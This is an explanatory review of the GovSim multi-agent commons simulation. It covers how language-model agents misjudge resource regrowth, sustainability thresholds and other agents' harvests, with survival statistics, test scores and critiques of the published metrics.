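# Why language-model agents misjudge resource regrowth and other agents' harvests

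## How a simulated commons works and what each agent must estimate

A commons is a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, a village pasture or a river's water, in which each user's harvest leaves less for the others. If the resource regrows, users have to weigh what they take now against what the remainder will yield later, and each bears only part of the loss from taking too much. Garrett Hardin gave the problem its familiar name in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), and he expected users who follow their own interest to ruin the resource. Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that had avoided this with their own rules, monitoring and norms.

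In recent years researchers have run versions of the problem with language models in place of people. A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model in words, carries out the decision in the model's reply and keeps a written memory for later decisions. Several such agents share a simulated lake, and in many experiments they empty it within a month or two, even though each would have earned more if all had caught less. Researchers cannot tell why from the empty lake alone. The agents may have misjudged how fast the fish breed, considered too few future months or expected the others to take the fish anyway. They may also have done what their instructions led them to prefer.

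### The rules of GovSim

Much of this work builds on one simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, in which five agents share a resource for at most 12 months. A single language model runs all five. Each agent has its own name and memory, and all receive the same description of the rules. In the fishery version the agents are fishermen on a lake. The stock, meaning the amount of the resource present at a given time, begins at 100 tons of fish, and the lake can hold no more than that. Every month follows the same order:

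1. Each agent privately chooses its harvest, the amount it will take from the stock that month, anywhere from 0 to 100 tons.
2. The simulation carries out all five choices at once. If they add up to more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none remain.
3. A moderator (the mayor, in the fishery) announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss the results in ordinary language. They can propose limits or bargain, but each still chooses freely the next month.
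4. The fish left in the lake double, up to the ceiling of 100 tons. This increase between one round and the next is the regrowth.
5. If the stock falls below 5 tons it collapses, and nobody can harvest anything more.

Between rounds, each agent writes down what it wants to remember from the conversation. Under the instructions, every ton earns a fisherman $1,000, and each one's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". In the worked example, the five fishermen catch 30 of the lake's 90 tons, and the remaining 60 reproduce to reach 100. The published fishery instructions mention neither the five-ton floor nor the twelfth month. An agent is therefore not told when it could make a last large catch, or that a lake with 4 tons left will not recover, even though the doubling rule alone would bring it to 8.

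The other two versions use the same arithmetic in different settings. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a common field of 100 hectares. Each flock eats one hectare of grass a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution version, factory owners on a river decide how many pallets of widgets to make. Each pallet pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean share doubles at the end of the month.

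### The sustainability threshold

Whether a month's fishing is safe depends on the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that leaves next round's stock no smaller than this round's. Piatti and colleagues write it as

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is the group's total harvest, and g is the growth rule, in this case doubling up to the ceiling. The threshold is the largest total harvest after which regrowth brings the stock back to at least h(t).

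With a full lake of 100 tons, a total harvest of 50 leaves 50, which double to 100. A harvest of 51 leaves 49, which double to only 98. The threshold is therefore 50 tons for the group, or 10 for each of five agents. With 60 tons in the lake, a harvest of 30 leaves 30, which double back to 60, so the threshold is 30 tons for the group, or 6 for each agent. The threshold is always half the stock, rounded down when the stock is odd.

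The safe share therefore changes with the stock. If five agents keep taking 10 tons each when the lake holds 60, they leave 10 tons, which grow to 20, and the next month's safe share is 2 tons each. Fishing exactly at the threshold, 6 tons each, would keep the lake at 60 tons without letting it recover. If the agents instead take only 2 tons each for one month, 50 tons remain, the lake fills up again and everyone can return to 10. Each agent gives up 4 tons that month and recovers them the next.

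### The estimates behind a single harvest

Each agent chooses only its own harvest, not the group's total. To choose well, it must estimate how much the resource will regrow, judge how much later months are worth, and forecast how much the other agents will harvest.

Regrowth should be easy to estimate, because the instructions state the rule. An agent has to subtract all five catches from the stock, double what is left, apply the ceiling and compare the result with the starting level. It must then divide the total permitted catch by five. A model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and Piatti and colleagues tested models on some of them with separate questions.

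Even an agent that gets the arithmetic right must decide how much later months are worth. Suppose the other four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake. The fifth can take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the fishery, or take 10 tons a month for twelve months and collect 120. Restraint yields twice as much, but only to an agent that looks far enough ahead. The planning horizon is the number of future rounds an agent considers when it chooses. An agent that considers only this month and the next compares 60 tons with 20 and empties the lake, even if it has made no error about the fish. An agent can also give harvests gradually less weight the later they come. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round of waiting. At a discount factor of 0.9, 10 tons next month count as 9 tons now.

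All of this assumes that the neighbours show restraint. If the other four are about to take 25 tons each, the lake will be empty at the end of the month whatever the fifth agent does, and holding back only leaves more for them. So the agent needs some theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and will do. Predicting the others' harvests is hardest in the first month, when no catches are public and the agents have not yet talked. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, attribute the earliest collapses mainly to this lack of discussion before the first harvest.

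An agent can avoid forecasting the others' harvests through universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. When the group is five copies of one model with identical instructions, the answer also predicts fairly well what will happen. Piatti and colleagues tested a condition that adds a sentence applying this reasoning to each agent's memory, with the threshold already calculated. The baseline results below come from their default condition, which omits that sentence.

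### What the metrics measure

GovSim reports six numbers for each model, including survival time and survival rate. Survival time is the number of rounds before collapse, up to 12, so a group that ruins the lake in its first month scores 1. Survival rate is the share of runs that reach the last round without collapse. Later papers do not always distinguish the two. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim's rules but removes the discussion, reports survival as a percentage of the 12 rounds. A group that always lasts six rounds scores 50% on that scale, though its survival rate as GovSim defines it is zero.

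Total gain is the amount an agent collects over a run, and GovSim sets its maximum at 120 tons (10 tons a month for 12 months). Efficiency is the whole group's harvest divided by 12 times the initial threshold, or 600 tons, and is capped at 100%. If five agents empty the lake immediately, they share 100 tons, so each gets 20 tons and the group's efficiency is 16.7%. Both figures recur throughout the results. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, computed over the five agents' gains. It is 100% whenever all five collect the same amount, even if they ruin the lake.

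As printed, the over-usage formula counts the actions in which one agent's harvest exceeds f(t), the threshold for the entire group, and divides that count by the number of agents times the months survived. On a full lake the threshold is 50 tons, so five agents could take 20 tons each, destroy the resource and record no over-usage.

The published scores cannot have come from that formula. Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery, and their GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tons each in a single month and scored 100% over-usage, which fits comparing each harvest with the equal share of 10 tons. In the original results, Claude-3 Haiku's fishery collapsed in the first month of every run and scored 35.71% each time. Five harvests can give only multiples of 20%, but 35.71% is five fourteenths, so the original calculation seems to have counted something besides harvests in its denominator.

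The two papers' over-usage scores are therefore not comparable. Llama-3-70B scores 39.4% in the original fishery and 100% in the rerun, although its groups lasted no more than two months in either. The metric can still be used to rank models roughly within one paper. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) removed the ambiguity for a related simulation by writing the equal share, f(t) divided by the number of agents, into the formula.

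### The 2024 baseline

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions, for a total of 15 runs. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% (eight of 15 runs), and a mean survival time of 9.3 months. Claude-3 Opus followed with 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo with 40%, Qwen-110B with 20% and GPT-4 with 6.7%. No other model reached the twelfth month in any run. With Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude-3 Haiku, the resource collapsed in the first month every time. These models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly as a baseline for later comparisons.

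The averages don't show how much results differed between versions that share the same mathematics. GPT-4-turbo survived all five fishery runs but none of the pasture runs, where it lasted two months. Claude-3 Opus survived three runs in the fishery and four in the pasture, but collapsed in the first month of every pollution run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other versions link two, such as sheep and grass. That would explain GPT-4-turbo's results but not those of Opus, which did at least as well in the pasture. With only five runs per version, the difference between Opus's three and four successes is too small to interpret. GPT-4-turbo's drop from five to none is harder to dismiss, and it means that a model able to keep to the threshold in one scenario could not be relied on to do so in another.

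Agents can also keep the lake alive while catching far less than they could. GPT-4o kept it alive in all five fishery runs, but its agents collected only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, or about 6 tons a month. Six tons is the safe share of a lake that has sunk to 60, so the total alone could come from a damaged stock. But the rerun by Curvo and colleagues found nearly the same gain with no over-usage. The lake stays full if no agent ever exceeds its equal share, so these agents were too cautious. The worked example in their instructions, in which five fishermen catch 30 tons, also 6 each, may have anchored them.

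### Newer models

Curvo and colleagues also tested models the original study did not cover, using the same five-agent fishery without the universalization sentence. DeepSeek-V3 played almost perfectly, lasting 12 months and gaining 119.4 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed almost at once. The reported gains for collapsed runs look unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B's mean is listed as 26.3 tons per agent after one month, but emptying the lake yields only 20 tons each. The total may include fish that agents requested but never received.

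*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests more recent models in a five-agent GovSim variant built to study self-governance, so its results are not a strict baseline. In its first game, six of eight models averaged more than 11 rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 10.4. Borah's simulation differs more from the original GovSim. Four agents share a pool worth 120 dollars that doubles each round, and each may take at most 30. In the symmetric game, where all four have equal power, five of the six models in the main results survived every run.

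| Model | Study | Agents | Mean survival time (max. 12) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Curvo and colleagues | 5 | 12.0 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Curvo and colleagues | 5 | 1.0 | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Curvo and colleagues | 5 | 1.0 | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Curvo and colleagues | 5 | 1.3 | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 12.0 | 97.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 10.4 | 75.5% |
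| GPT-5.4 Mini | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 12.0 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 12.0 | 72.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 12.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 12.0 | 96.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 11.2 | 56.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | *Can Agents Adapt* | 5 | 6.8 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 | Borah | 4 | 12.0 | 100.0% |
| o3 | Borah | 4 | 12.0 | 100.0% |
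| Llama-3.3-70B | Borah | 4 | 12.0 | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | Borah | 4 | 12.0 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Borah | 4 | 12.0 | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | Borah | 4 | 8.8 | 75.0% |

Recent models do not normally collapse the resource in the first month, but not all of them succeed. A group can also last many rounds while losing most of its agents. Mistral Large 3 averaged 11.2 rounds, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived. The GPT-5.4 models resemble GPT-4o in the old fishery because they keep the resource alive but leave more than a quarter of the sustainable harvest untaken.

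GPT-4o-mini appears twice in the table, with opposite results. In GovSim's fishery it ruined the lake in a month, and in Borah's game it survived all five runs. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing until somebody catches them. Borah's game gives each agent one point for every three dollars it extracts, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes three dollars therefore gains one point and loses three quarters of a point, a net gain of only 0.25 in that round. An agent that considers only the current round has far less reason to overharvest than it would in GovSim.

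Llama-3.3-70B shows a similar contrast. It survived every run of Borah's symmetric game, but its five-agent GovSim groups had much room to improve in Shen, Shang and colleagues' (2026) *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They tested it alongside GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B in groups of three and five, and gave each group a composite score based mostly on survival and low over-usage. When they told the agents in the prompts that they were on good terms with each other, Llama's five-agent score rose by as much as 41 points, while GPT-4.1's barely changed.

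Shen and colleagues also tried adding the seemingly harmless statement that all relations between the agents were neutral. In three-agent groups, this lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with the unmodified prompt. A baseline GovSim score depends on the wording of the instructions as well as the model, so small differences between papers may come from the wording alone.

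## Four tests of where the calculation fails

To find out which step of the agents' reasoning goes wrong, Piatti and colleagues gave the same models separate questions outside the simulation. Each model received the usual description of the fishery, pasture or river and a single memory giving the current stock, but no conversation or record of earlier harvests. The researchers wrote four kinds of question and varied the numbers to produce 150 problems of each kind for each scenario, with stocks from 10 to 100.

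### One problem of each kind

Suppose the lake holds 60 tons of fish.

In the prediction test, labelled (a) in the original, the model is told what every fisherman will catch and has to work out next month's stock. If the stock is 60 tons and each of the five fishermen catches 8, the remaining 20 tons double to 40. With a stock of N and a catch of M per fisherman, the correct answer is 2(N − 5M), limited to between 0 and 100.

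In the harvest test, (b), the model chooses how many tons to catch this month, between 0 and 60. The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but the question doesn't mention sustainability. An answer passes if it lies between zero and the sustainability threshold.

In the guided threshold test, (c), the model must assume that all five fishermen catch the same amount, and find the most each can take while leaving enough fish to double to at least 60 tons. The answer is the equal share, 6 tons.

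The unguided threshold test, (d), repeats that question without the sentence about equal catches. The expected answer is still 6 tons.

Apart from rounding, the answer to the threshold questions is always a tenth of the stock, and the 100-ton ceiling never affects it. A model that finds this shortcut needs only one division, even though these questions look harder than the prediction question because they require working backwards from the result. The prediction question has two changing numbers, and in some problems the ceiling also affects the answer.

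### What counts as sustainable in the harvest test

The harvest test has the same ambiguity as the over-usage formula. Piatti and colleagues score it against f(t), the threshold for the whole group, so taken literally, one agent could claim 30 of the 60 tons and pass. They don't say whether they divided the threshold by five, in which case any claim above 6 tons would fail.

The equal share is much more likely to be the standard. The paper refers to f(t) in the same way when it describes how the two threshold tests were marked, and the right answer in those tests has to be the amount per fisherman, or models could hardly have scored close to 100%. The simulated harvests also fit this reading. In the GovSim fishery, Llama-2-70B's agents finished every run with exactly 20 tons each. Random allocation of scarce fish would almost never produce that result, so each agent must have asked for 20.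 On a full lake, that is well below the group threshold of 50 but twice the equal share of 10. If the group total had been the standard, a model that fished this way should have passed often, but Llama-2-70B passed only 7% of the fishery problems.

Even with an equal share as the standard, whether one harvest is sustainable depends on what the others take. If the other four fishermen take 5 tons each from a 60-ton lake, the fifth can take 10 and the stock will still recover to 60. If they take 12 each and the fifth takes 6, only 6 tons remain. The harvest test therefore measures whether a model stays within its fair share, and a model that catches nothing passes. A model that maximizes only this month's income can fail without any mistake in arithmetic, and so can one that predicts that its neighbours will strip the lake.

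### The scores

Each table cell lists results for the fishery, pasture and pollution versions, in that order. The four test columns show the share of correct answers, and the last column shows mean survival time in months. The table omits GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo because the published fishery scores have two rows labelled GPT-4, while the scores for the other versions have only one.

| Model | Prediction (a) | Harvest (b) | Guided threshold (c) | Unguided threshold (d) | Survival time |
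|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.53 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.73 | 12.0 / 6.6 / 9.2 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.94 / 0.99 | 9.6 / 10.2 / 1.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 0.78 / 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.13 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.15 / 0.52 | 6.6 / 3.2 / 3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.66 / 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.13 / 0.49 | 3.4 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
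| Claude-3 Sonnet | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.10 | 2.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 / 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 1.4 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.61 / 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.10 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.16 / 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.97 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
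| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 / 0.63 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.52 / 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.00 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.21 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 / 0.32 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.27 / 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
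| Llama-2-13B | 0.43 / 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

Many of the weaker models could usually predict what a given harvest would do to the resource but could not reliably work out the largest safe harvest. In the pasture, Claude-3 Haiku predicted next month's grass correctly in 80% of problems but never found the largest safe number of flocks. GPT-3.5 scored 91% and 37% on the same two tests. Such an agent could still stay within the safe limit by being cautious.

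The low prediction scores in the pollution version are harder to interpret because the question, as printed, asks how polluted the river will be next month, while the marking formula gives the share of clean water. Suppose 60% of the river is clean and each factory makes 8 pallets. Next month 40% will be clean and 60% polluted, so a model that correctly answers 60% to the printed question is marked wrong. This mismatch may be why GPT-3.5 fell from 91% in the pasture version to 6% here, and Haiku from 80% to 7%. GPT-4o still scored 95%, perhaps because it read the question as asking about clean water, like the rest of the instructions.

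Wording matters more in these tests than the number of problems suggests, because all 150 problems of one kind in one version share a single template. A model that misreads the template can repeat its mistake 150 times. In the harvest and threshold tests, only the stock changes, and it has just 91 possible values (the whole numbers from 10 to 100), so many of the problems must be repeats. The published margins of error, about 8 percentage points for a score near 50%, account for the number of problems but not for how the question is phrased.

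### Llama-3-70B calculated the limit and did not use it

Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, is the clearest case of a model that can do the calculations but whose groups still collapse. It solved every guided threshold problem in the fishery and 97% in each of the other versions. But in the harvest test, it kept to the limit in 4% of fishery problems, 3% of pollution problems and none of the pasture problems. Its groups exhausted the resource in the first month of all 15 GovSim runs.

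The pasture shows this gap best because Llama-3-70B also predicted next month's grass correctly there in 76% of problems. In the fishery, its predictions were correct in only 16%, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect threshold score. If the stocks and catches are spread evenly over their ranges, the 100-ton ceiling matters in only about one problem in six, so forgetting it can't explain the low score. The model may have found the threshold with the one-division shortcut without being able to predict the lake's next stock, or it may have misread the fishery question the same way each time.

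The guided question also gives the model the goal of finding the largest catch that won't shrink the stock. In the harvest test, the model is told only that each fisherman wants a high income over many months. It has to infer that this income depends on next month's stock, and then work out the limit. Llama-3-70B may not have made that inference. Or it may have worked out the limit and exceeded it anyway, because it predicted that the others would overfish or gave later months little weight. The scores are compatible with all of these explanations. The model's step-by-step answers might help to distinguish them, but Piatti and colleagues don't break down the reasoning behind the failed harvests.

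Claude-3 Opus shows the same gap in the pollution version. It scored 100% on the guided threshold test and 99% on the unguided one, but chose a sustainable harvest only 10% of the time, and its groups collapsed in the first month of every run. Even GPT-4o, which had the highest survival rate, did much better at calculating the limit than at keeping to it.

GPT-4o's gap between the fishery simulation and the harvest test may come partly from the range of stocks. A group that manages its lake well rarely sees it fall below 60 tons, while the test includes stocks as low as 10, where the equal share is a single ton. In the simulation, GPT-4o's agents caught about 6 tons a month on average. A model that always took 5 tons would pass the test at every stock from 50 upwards, or 56% of the possible values, and one that always took 6 would pass at 45%. GPT-4o scored 53%, so it could have been catching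 5 or 6 tons regardless of the stock, which is too much when the lake is depleted.

Piatti and colleagues argue instead that agents reach sustainable norms by talking. As further evidence, they cite the finding that no model acting alone chose a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time, averaged over the three versions. Their runs without discussion support this in two versions. GPT-4o's survival time fell from 6.6 to 4.0 months in the pasture and from 9.2 to 2.4 in the pollution version. In the fishery, its agents exceeded the limit far more often without discussion, but still lasted all 12 months in every run.

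### How closely the tests fit survival time

For each test, the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over the three versions, plotted it against the model's average survival time, and fitted a straight line. R² measures the fit: it is 1 when all points lie on the line and 0 when the line does no better than a simple baseline guess. All four R² values are high, and the harvest test has the highest.

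These values overstate how well the line fits. Such values normally measure how much better the line predicts survival time than a baseline guess that every model survives for the average time. Recalculating from the published accuracies and survival times reproduces all four reported values to two decimals only if the line is forced through zero and the baseline is a guess of zero months. The match also requires using 15 models and treating the first of the two fishery rows labelled GPT-4 as GPT-4-turbo. Every model survives at least one month, so a guess of zero is easy to beat. The usual method gives lower values from the same data.

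| Test | Reported R² | R² by the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (a) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Harvest (b) | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Guided threshold (c) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Unguided threshold (d) | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The order of the tests stays the same, but predicting the stock now accounts for less than half of the differences in survival. Llama-3-70B has a large effect on the threshold results. Without it, the R² for the guided test rises from 0.55 to 0.84, so among the other models, those that could calculate the limit tended to survive longer.

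That pattern doesn't show that the models survived because they could do the calculation. Eleven of the 15 models averaged less than two months, so each line mostly separates four stronger models from the weak ones. The models range from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o, and the stronger ones are better at arithmetic, at following long instructions and at much else. Almost any demanding reasoning test might rank them in a similar order. Piatti and colleagues fitted each test separately and did not compare the results with a general measure of ability, which could have shown whether the fishing questions predict survival beyond what general ability predicts. An experiment that changes only what one model knows would be stronger evidence, and the universalization condition comes closer to that by giving the model the threshold.

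The harvest test has the best fit partly because it resembles the outcome it is meant to explain. At a stock of 100, its fishery prompt is almost identical to the one each agent receives for its first catch in GovSim, and most of the weak groups ruined the resource with that catch. A model's answers to the harvest test are therefore closer to a sample of its behaviour in the simulation than to a measure of an underlying skill.

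The scores also don't reliably explain why the same model succeeds in one version and fails in another. Opus passed 13% of the harvest problems in the pasture version and 10% in the pollution version, and it calculated the limit almost perfectly in both. But its groups lasted 10.2 months in the pasture version and one month in the pollution version. Its prediction score fell from 55% to 11%, but the mismatch between clean and polluted water affects that score.

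### The unguided test does not measure a forecast

Piatti and colleagues give more weight to the unguided threshold test than to the others. They describe it as calculating the threshold "by forming a belief about actions of other agents". They conclude that models able to form such beliefs survive longer than models that must be told to assume equal catches. Their introduction reports a correlation of 0.83 between this ability and survival time, close to the R² of 0.82 in their results.

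The test does not support that conclusion, because the model never has to predict what another fisherman will catch. It sees no earlier catches, and the researchers do not compare its answer with what other agents later do. The model only has to divide the group's 30 tons by five without being explicitly reminded that the shares are equal. The question still asks how much "each fisherman" can catch, which already suggests one limit for all five.

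A model that predicted the other agents' catches for itself could lose marks for doing so. If it expected the other four to take nothing, it could safely catch 30 tons from a 60-ton lake. If it expected them to take 12 tons each, only 12 tons would be left before it fished, and the lake could not recover to 60 however little it caught. Under the marking scheme, 6 tons is correct and both of these conclusions are wrong, even if one of the forecasts behind them turned out to be right.

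The drop from the guided to the unguided test shows how much a model depends on a fully specified question. GPT-3.5's score in the fishery fell from 61% to 1% without the sentence about equal catches. It may have stopped dividing by five and reported the group's total, but this is a guess without seeing its wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 97% with the sentence and 100% without it. Llama-3-70B answered 97% of the unguided pollution problems correctly but still exhausted the river in the first month of every run, so its near-perfect score on this test did not lead to restraint.

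A direct test of forecasting would show a model several months of catches, ask it to predict a particular neighbour's next harvest, and compare the prediction with the actual harvest. Researchers have studied this kind of prediction in other games and in general theory-of-mind tests, but none of GovSim's four tests includes it.

Piatti and colleagues also claim more broadly that most models fail because they cannot work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group, but none of the four tests covers more than one month. In the prediction example, five catches of 8 tons take the lake from 60 tons to 40 after regrowth. If the fishermen repeat those catches the following month, they remove all 40 tons and the fishery collapses. A model could answer the prediction question correctly and still fail to predict that collapse. To test the claim directly, the researchers would also have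 had to ask about the second month.

### No repeats on newer models found

A search found no repeats of the four tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Later work concentrates on the simulation itself. Curvo and colleagues set out to check two of the original claims, about which models survive and about universalization. Shen and colleagues report GovSim's outcome metrics, which measure how a group fared rather than what its agents could calculate.

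This does not explain the most interesting change since 2024, which is that some recent small models can keep the resource from collapsing. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found this in particular for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama-3-70B, and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* also extended the simulation to reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that they did better than their baseline counterparts but used more computation.

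Longer reasoning might help a model calculate the limit, or it might prompt a model that can already calculate it to do so before choosing a harvest. The harvest and guided threshold tests could distinguish between these explanations. If a reasoning model and its baseline counterpart both scored near 100% on the guided test but only the reasoning model passed the harvest test, the improvement would come from using the calculation. If the baseline model failed both tests, better arithmetic could be enough to explain the improvement.

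Survival times alone can't show where the calculation fails. In the third game of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.8 rounds in one condition and 3.6 in another, though its arithmetic may have been equally good in both.

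## Misjudging how the resource regrows

An agent in GovSim can be almost right about the safe harvest and the fishery can still collapse, because every ton the group takes above the limit leaves two fewer tons of fish next month. When the fish double each month, a group that takes 2% too much each month ends the fishery halfway through the year. The four tests only marked answers right or wrong, so their scores do not measure how much damage a wrong answer would do.

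### How a one-ton error grows

Suppose the five fishermen take the same total harvest, H, every month. As long as the lake is below its ceiling, next month's stock is

h(t+1) = 2(h(t) − H)

The threshold is half the stock, so a harvest of H is exactly sustainable when the lake holds 2H tons. Subtracting both sides of the equation from 2H gives

2H − h(t+1) = 2(2H − h(t))

So if the stock is short of 2H, the shortfall doubles every month.

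With H = 51, the lake would need 102 tons to sustain the harvest, but it can hold only 100. The shortfall is 2 tons in the first month and doubles every month, so the stock falls from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38. In month six the fishermen try to take 51 tons, find only 38 and empty the lake. This happens even if just one fisherman takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each. With H = 60, the shortfall starts at 20 tons and the fishermen empty the lake in month three.

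| Total harvest per month | Stock at the start of each month | Collapse | Total catch over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 throughout | none | 588 |
| 50 | 100 throughout | none | 600 |
| 51 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | month 6 | 293 |
| 52 | 100, 96, 88, 72, 40 | month 5 | 248 |
| 54 | 100, 92, 76, 44 | month 4 | 206 |
| 60 | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 | 160 |

Doubling the excess shortens the group's survival by only about one month, so survival time is a poor measure of how far the group exceeded the limit. For example, a group may last six months if it exceeds the limit by one ton, and still last three if it exceeds it by ten.

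The direction of the error matters much more. Taking one ton too little every month loses the group 12 tons over the year, because the ceiling on the stock stops the uncaught fish from accumulating, while taking one ton too much loses it 307 tons. An agent that is unsure of its arithmetic should therefore aim well below the limit.

Even a correct rule becomes dangerous if the agents treat it as fixed. Suppose the group accidentally takes 51 tons one month, and then each agent goes back to taking 10 tons a month. The stock falls to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the lake is empty in month seven. The agents see the new stock every month and could correct the slip, but the early declines are small. Even if the group took 51 tons every month, the lake would lose only 6 tons in the first two months, then 56 in the next three.

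Piatti and colleagues reproduce a conversation from a GPT-4 fishery in which agents reason about this margin. The agents have caught 49 tons between them, and one of them, John, correctly works out that the lake will refill but that they are "cutting it close". Kate proposes a joint limit of 40 tons so that more fish can reproduce and the population will be healthier. Her reason is wrong, since a lake with 60 tons left refills to the same 100 tons as a lake with 50. The limit still has some value as a safeguard, because if everyone aims for 8 tons, one agent can take 18 and the lake will still be full next month. In exchange, the group catches 10 tons a month less than the lake can sustain.

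### Recovering from a reduced stock

Once the stock has fallen, the agents have to distinguish a harvest that stops the decline from one that reverses it. When the lake is down to 80 tons, harvesting the threshold of 40 only keeps it there. To refill it in one month, they must leave at least 50 tons, so they can take no more than 30, or 6 each.

The group makes up this loss the next month, when it can take 50 tons again, and from the third month on it catches 10 tons a month more than if it had kept taking 40. A slight cut also works, because doubling compounds small increases in the stock as well as small decreases: at 39 tons a month, the stock rises from 80 to 82, 86, 94 and then 100. But this takes four months, in which the group catches 156 tons, compared with 180 from one sharp cut followed by three months at 50.

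Below 50 tons, the lake cannot refill in a single month even if nobody fishes. To refill it from 38 tons, the group would have to catch nothing for a month, which brings the stock to 76, and then take at most 26 the next month. An agent that waits until the decline is obvious therefore has to propose a complete halt, and the other four have to agree to it.

### The same arithmetic in three settings

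GPT-4o's groups survived for an average of 12.0 months in the fishery, 6.6 in the pasture and 9.2 in the river pollution version, although the resource behaves identically in all three. They reached the twelfth month in all five fishery runs, one of five pasture runs and two of five pollution runs. The difference between the pasture and pollution versions could easily be chance, but the fishery seems to be easier for this model.

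Piatti and colleagues suggest that the second variable in the other two versions is responsible. Converting between the variables takes almost no arithmetic, since one flock eats one hectare and one pallet pollutes 1% of the river. The extra step could still distract a model or lead it to double the wrong quantity.

If so, models should predict next month's grass less accurately than next month's fish. But 11 of the 14 models whose scores can be matched across the scenarios did better on the prediction test in the pasture than in the fishery, and GPT-4o did about equally well in both.

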